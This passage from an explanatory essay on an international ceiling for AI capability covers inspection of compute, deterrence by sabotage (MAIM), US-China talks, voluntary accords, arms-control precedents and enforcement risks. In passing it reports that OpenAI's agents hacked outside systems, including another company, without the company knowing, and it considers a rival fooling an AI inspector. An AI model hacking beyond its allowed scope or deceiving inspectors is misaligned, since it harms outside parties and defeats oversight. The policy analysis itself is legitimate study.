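| 3% | 15% |

So detection doesn't have to be perfect. Even a government that saw no danger would hold back if it had a 50% chance of failing and being punished. A harsher penalty that left it with −40 would lower the chance needed to 29%. But if the only consequence were having to stop and return to 60, nothing short of certain detection would deter such a government, because a failed attempt would leave it no worse off.

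Other states also have to detect a secret project before it succeeds. If they had a 5% chance of discovering it each month, they would catch a two-year project 71% of the time, a one-year project 46% of the time and a six-month project only 26% of the time. Nuclear negotiators have the same worry about "breakout time," the time a country would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so. A lower ceiling is more stable largely because a cheat would need longer to get from there to superintelligence, which gives other states more time to find out.

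### What inspectors can check

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, finishing in 100 days takes

10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11,600 chips.

With cooling, they would draw roughly 16 megawatts, enough for a small town. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 116 chips and less electricity than a large supermarket, so it would be much harder to find.

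| What inspectors want to know | Best evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips factories make | Records and visits at a handful of factories | Low |
| Where the large data centres are | Electricity use, satellite images, sales records | Low |
| Whether a declared site is training a large model | Physical access and monitoring of the chips | Moderate |
| Whether a site is doing reinforcement learning | Detailed records of what each chip runs | High |
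| Whether a small group is training a model | Informers, police work, missing chips | High |
| Whether somebody has found a better method | Interviews and whistleblowers | Very high |

At declared sites, Scher and colleagues would first distinguish training new models from running existing ones. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do this with fewer visits by inspectors. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction, but inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of each approved model's parameters and check it again later, since any further training would change them. This check would catch a company that retrained an approved model and deployed it again, but not one that trained a hidden copy.

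Better training methods leave the least evidence, because a new technique may be just a few pages of mathematics, which a government could keep secret for a long time. But the government would still need chips to use the technique at scale, and inspectors might notice those.

Governments may also refuse inspections for fear of losing trade or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a site's code and commands and report only whether it complies. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible, and the method would suit a ceiling well. But both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, and a government could suspect that its rival had built a way to fool the inspector.

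### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a voluntary halt would work, because armies want the abilities it would forbid and a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They would rely instead on the threat of sabotage, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Their reasoning starts with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. The rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't, so the state has strong reasons to act before either happens. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training process, as the Stuxnet computer worm did with Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the cooling or power supply of the rival's data centre, and finally bomb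 the data centre.

The builder couldn't do much to protect itself. Above-ground data centres can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. The rival could also sabotage the site before it opened. If every government knows this, none will expect its project to succeed, so none will make a serious attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default and requires no treaty.

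Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the standoff stable. They think rivals should make clear which kinds of attack would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The last proposal is modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

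In the incentive model, sabotage is a punishment with the advantage of not depending on a council's vote. There are several objections, some of them serious.

- **Seeing the danger.** A government can only sabotage what it recognises. In July 2026, OpenAI itself didn't know that its agents were attacking another company, so a foreign intelligence service could easily miss a breakthrough inside a laboratory. It could also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for superintelligence.
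- **Credibility.** Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM threatens a first strike in peacetime, perhaps against a nuclear power, over something that hasn't happened yet. A leader might well hesitate, and the rival might count on that.
- **Lasting effect.** Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the methods, and copies of a trained model may survive elsewhere. Sabotage would often gain only months.
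- **Side effects.** Corrupting a training run is supposed to produce a weak model, but it might produce a capable one with stranger goals. For anyone worried about alignment, that would be worse than leaving the run alone.
- **A closing window.** AI that is very good at finding security flaws can also help its owner to fix them, so the leading country may become harder to sabotage just as sabotage becomes most urgent.

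Deterrence of this kind would work better as support for a treaty than as a substitute for one. A treaty that limits chips and training runs gives everyone the same definition of a violation, which makes a strike less likely to come as a surprise. MIRI's draft agreement takes this approach by permitting force as a last resort. Without a shared definition, each government would have to decide for itself, under great pressure, when a rival had gone too far.

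### Who could break a ceiling in late 2026

China would be the country most likely to overtake the United States if American companies stopped, but it has far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy is the second-tier H200, and that it has ordered few while it tries to build its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips, though he has an interest in saying that US restrictions on chip sales work.

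The gap between models is much smaller. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. In October Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, and nobody could recall it. A government or company that broke a ceiling would therefore start only months behind the frontier.

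Part of the reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that one American official considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese development call it one factor among several. Distillation matters less under a ceiling than in a race, because if every leader stopped at human level, followers would have no stronger model to copy. To go further, they would need their own research and a great many chips.

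The shortage of chips would therefore protect a ceiling better than it protects the American lead. If every country may run human-level AI and none may go beyond it, the country with the most chips can run the most copies. The United States would therefore keep much of its economic advantage, although Scher and colleagues list the loss of its technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. China would have reason to demand better access to chips in return for signing, and those chips would make it easier for China to break the agreement later.

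### What governments and companies have agreed

None of the agreements of late 2026 limits how capable AI may become.

The most important contacts are between the United States and China. Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In September they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, though it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to require a warning (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two governments to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

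At that meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A government could accept both principles and still build AI far more capable than people. Trump used the summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports, and his administration further restricted China's access to chips in the same week.

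The dialogue could still make a future ceiling more likely to hold. In the incentive model, an agreement is likely to fail when governments disagree about the risk, and officials who test AI models in the same way are more likely to reach similar conclusions about it. A warning channel could also prevent one side from mistaking an accident for cheating.

On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have independent board members oversee all of it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start"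 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Amodei and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown that month, whereas Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, wanted to move at full speed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). All four could sign the accord because it doesn't slow anyone down. Basu adds that, on the day of the ceremony, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Audits might have helped, but a company's promise to police itself is weakest when the company doesn't want to know what an audit would find.

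The Paris Call of 9 November has more countries behind it, but not the United States or China, which matter most. Six countries, led by France, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but set no shared limits on risk. The text (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which a ceiling would also need.

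Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A baseline could include a limit on capability, but Guterres didn't propose such a limit. The Express Tribune calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two leading countries compete.

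The Barbados summit also showed what poorer countries might want in return for joining an agreement. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants asked for regional pools of AI chips that many countries could share. Such pools would give countries more reason to stay in the agreement, and inspectors could watch a few shared pools much more easily than many small national ones.

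### Three precedents

Governments have kept dangerous technologies in check before, with mixed results.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and today only nine countries have them. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they learned its size only after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty has still kept the number of nuclear states far below what Kennedy feared, helped by American security guarantees to allies and by pressure on countries that seemed tempted to build a bomb.

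The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is a much worse precedent. It bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and in the model a cautious state might break an agreement for the same reason.

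National laws and scientific opinion have been the main restraints on editing the genes of human embryos to produce children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins with edited genes. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The restraints didn't prevent his experiment, but they seem to have discouraged imitators, since the practice didn't spread in the years that followed.

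| Technology | Inspections | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, stricter after 1991 | Security and status | Nine nuclear powers instead of dozens |
| Biological weapons | None routinely | Uncertain military value | A huge secret breach |
| Edited embryos | National regulators | Little money, no military value | One known violation, widely condemned |
| AI beyond human level | Not yet | Possibly enormous wealth and military power | Unknown |

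These comparisons support inspections, but AI differs from all of them in ways that mostly make a ceiling harder to keep. Nuclear weapons and edited embryos earn very little money, whereas companies expect more capable AI to be extremely profitable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons and mainly restrained everyone else, but a ceiling on AI has to restrain the leaders. Building AI of a given capability also gets three times easier every year, which hasn't been true of enriching uranium.

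The biggest difference is how much failure the world can tolerate. Non-proliferation has failed several times, and people have lived with the result, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be one too many. Suppose ten states or companies could break a ceiling, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding each year. The chance that nobody has done so after ten years is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Matching the record of nuclear non-proliferation might therefore not be enough for a ceiling meant to last generations, but it could be very useful for one meant to last five or ten years.

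A nuclear weapon is meant to endanger other countries, but no country has a use for an AI that kills its own leaders. This difference helps, because governments that came to believe in the danger would want restraint for selfish reasons.

### The jump if a ceiling breaks late

A ceiling that breaks could leave the world worse off than having no ceiling at all, because chips and methods may keep improving while it holds. Without a ceiling, AI improves over many generations of models, and people have a chance to learn from each. If a ceiling fails after five years, the first country to break it could use all the improvements made in that time at once.

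The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate for chips, investment and methods roughly indicate the size of the jump. At the recent pace, larger training runs and better methods together amount to about a twelvefold increase a year, so each jump can be converted into years of progress.

| What continues during a five-year ceiling | Increase available to the first cheat | Equivalent at the recent pace |
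|---|---|---|
| No new chips and no better methods | None | None |
| Cheaper chips, with constant spending | About 8 times | 10 months |
| Cheaper chips and better methods | About 1,800 times | 3 years |
| Cheaper chips, better methods and growing investment | About 180,000 times | 5 years |

A ceiling at human level would probably produce one of the larger jumps, because companies would keep buying chips to run human-level workers. The figures are crude, and a cheater wouldn't control every chip in the world. But accumulated hardware also shortens the breakout time. If a secret project took six months instead of two years, the chance of catching it in the earlier example would fall from 71% to 26%, too low to deter a government that sees little danger.

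Safety research would also have five more years, so the jump wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous than the same progress without a ceiling. But researchers couldn't test their methods on the generations of AI that the jump would skip. If a ceiling has to end, lifting it in small steps would be much safer than letting it collapse, so an agreement should include a plan for raising it even if most members hope never to use it.

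Governments could reduce the jump in AI capability that would follow a breach of the ceiling by limiting chip production and restricting research into better methods. Each restriction would make a breach less dangerous but would also give more power to the people who enforce it.

### Who would hold the power to enforce it

An agency that enforces a ceiling has to know where the chips are, what they run and who may use them. This can be ordinary regulation, but a government could also use the same powers to refuse computing power to an opposition party or a critical newspaper, search a company's records for political reasons or threaten inconvenient researchers with prosecution.

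People who oppose restrictions on AI most fear that enforcing them would concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" camp that argues even export controls on chips would do this and make a world government possible, and they reply that selling advanced chips to anyone who can pay is not a credible security policy. That is a fair answer on exports, but it doesn't settle who would oversee the people enforcing a ceiling.

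Exemptions may be a bigger threat to a ceiling than failures of inspection. Armies and intelligence agencies will ask to exceed the ceiling to prepare for rivals who cheat. If they succeed, the organisations with the least outside scrutiny will have the most capable AI. Foreign governments will assume the worst about what those organisations are doing, and will hardly see the ceiling as a limit if the state is exempt.

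Established companies could also gain, because a large company can afford licences, auditors and lawyers more easily than a small one. Under the White House accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, which may eventually become law. If they do, today's leading companies will have written rules that their future competitors must follow, and Nvidia will have helped to write rules for its own customers.

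However, a limit on capability also works against incumbents. If the leading companies have to stop at human level, others can catch up, perhaps within months, and customers would then choose mainly on price. The lasting advantages would be chips and permission to operate. To protect competition, a government could therefore make licences cheap for developers well below the limit and prevent the largest companies from buying up most of the chips.

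The risk of abuse depends a great deal on how intrusive enforcement has to be. Inspecting chip factories and a few hundred large data centres would give officials little power over ordinary people, and courts could review their decisions. Tracking small groups of chips and restricting what researchers may publish would give officials much more power. As AI methods improve, enforcement has to become more intrusive each year. A ceiling that lasts a few years could therefore rely on powers that most democracies already use for nuclear materials, but a permanent one probably could not.
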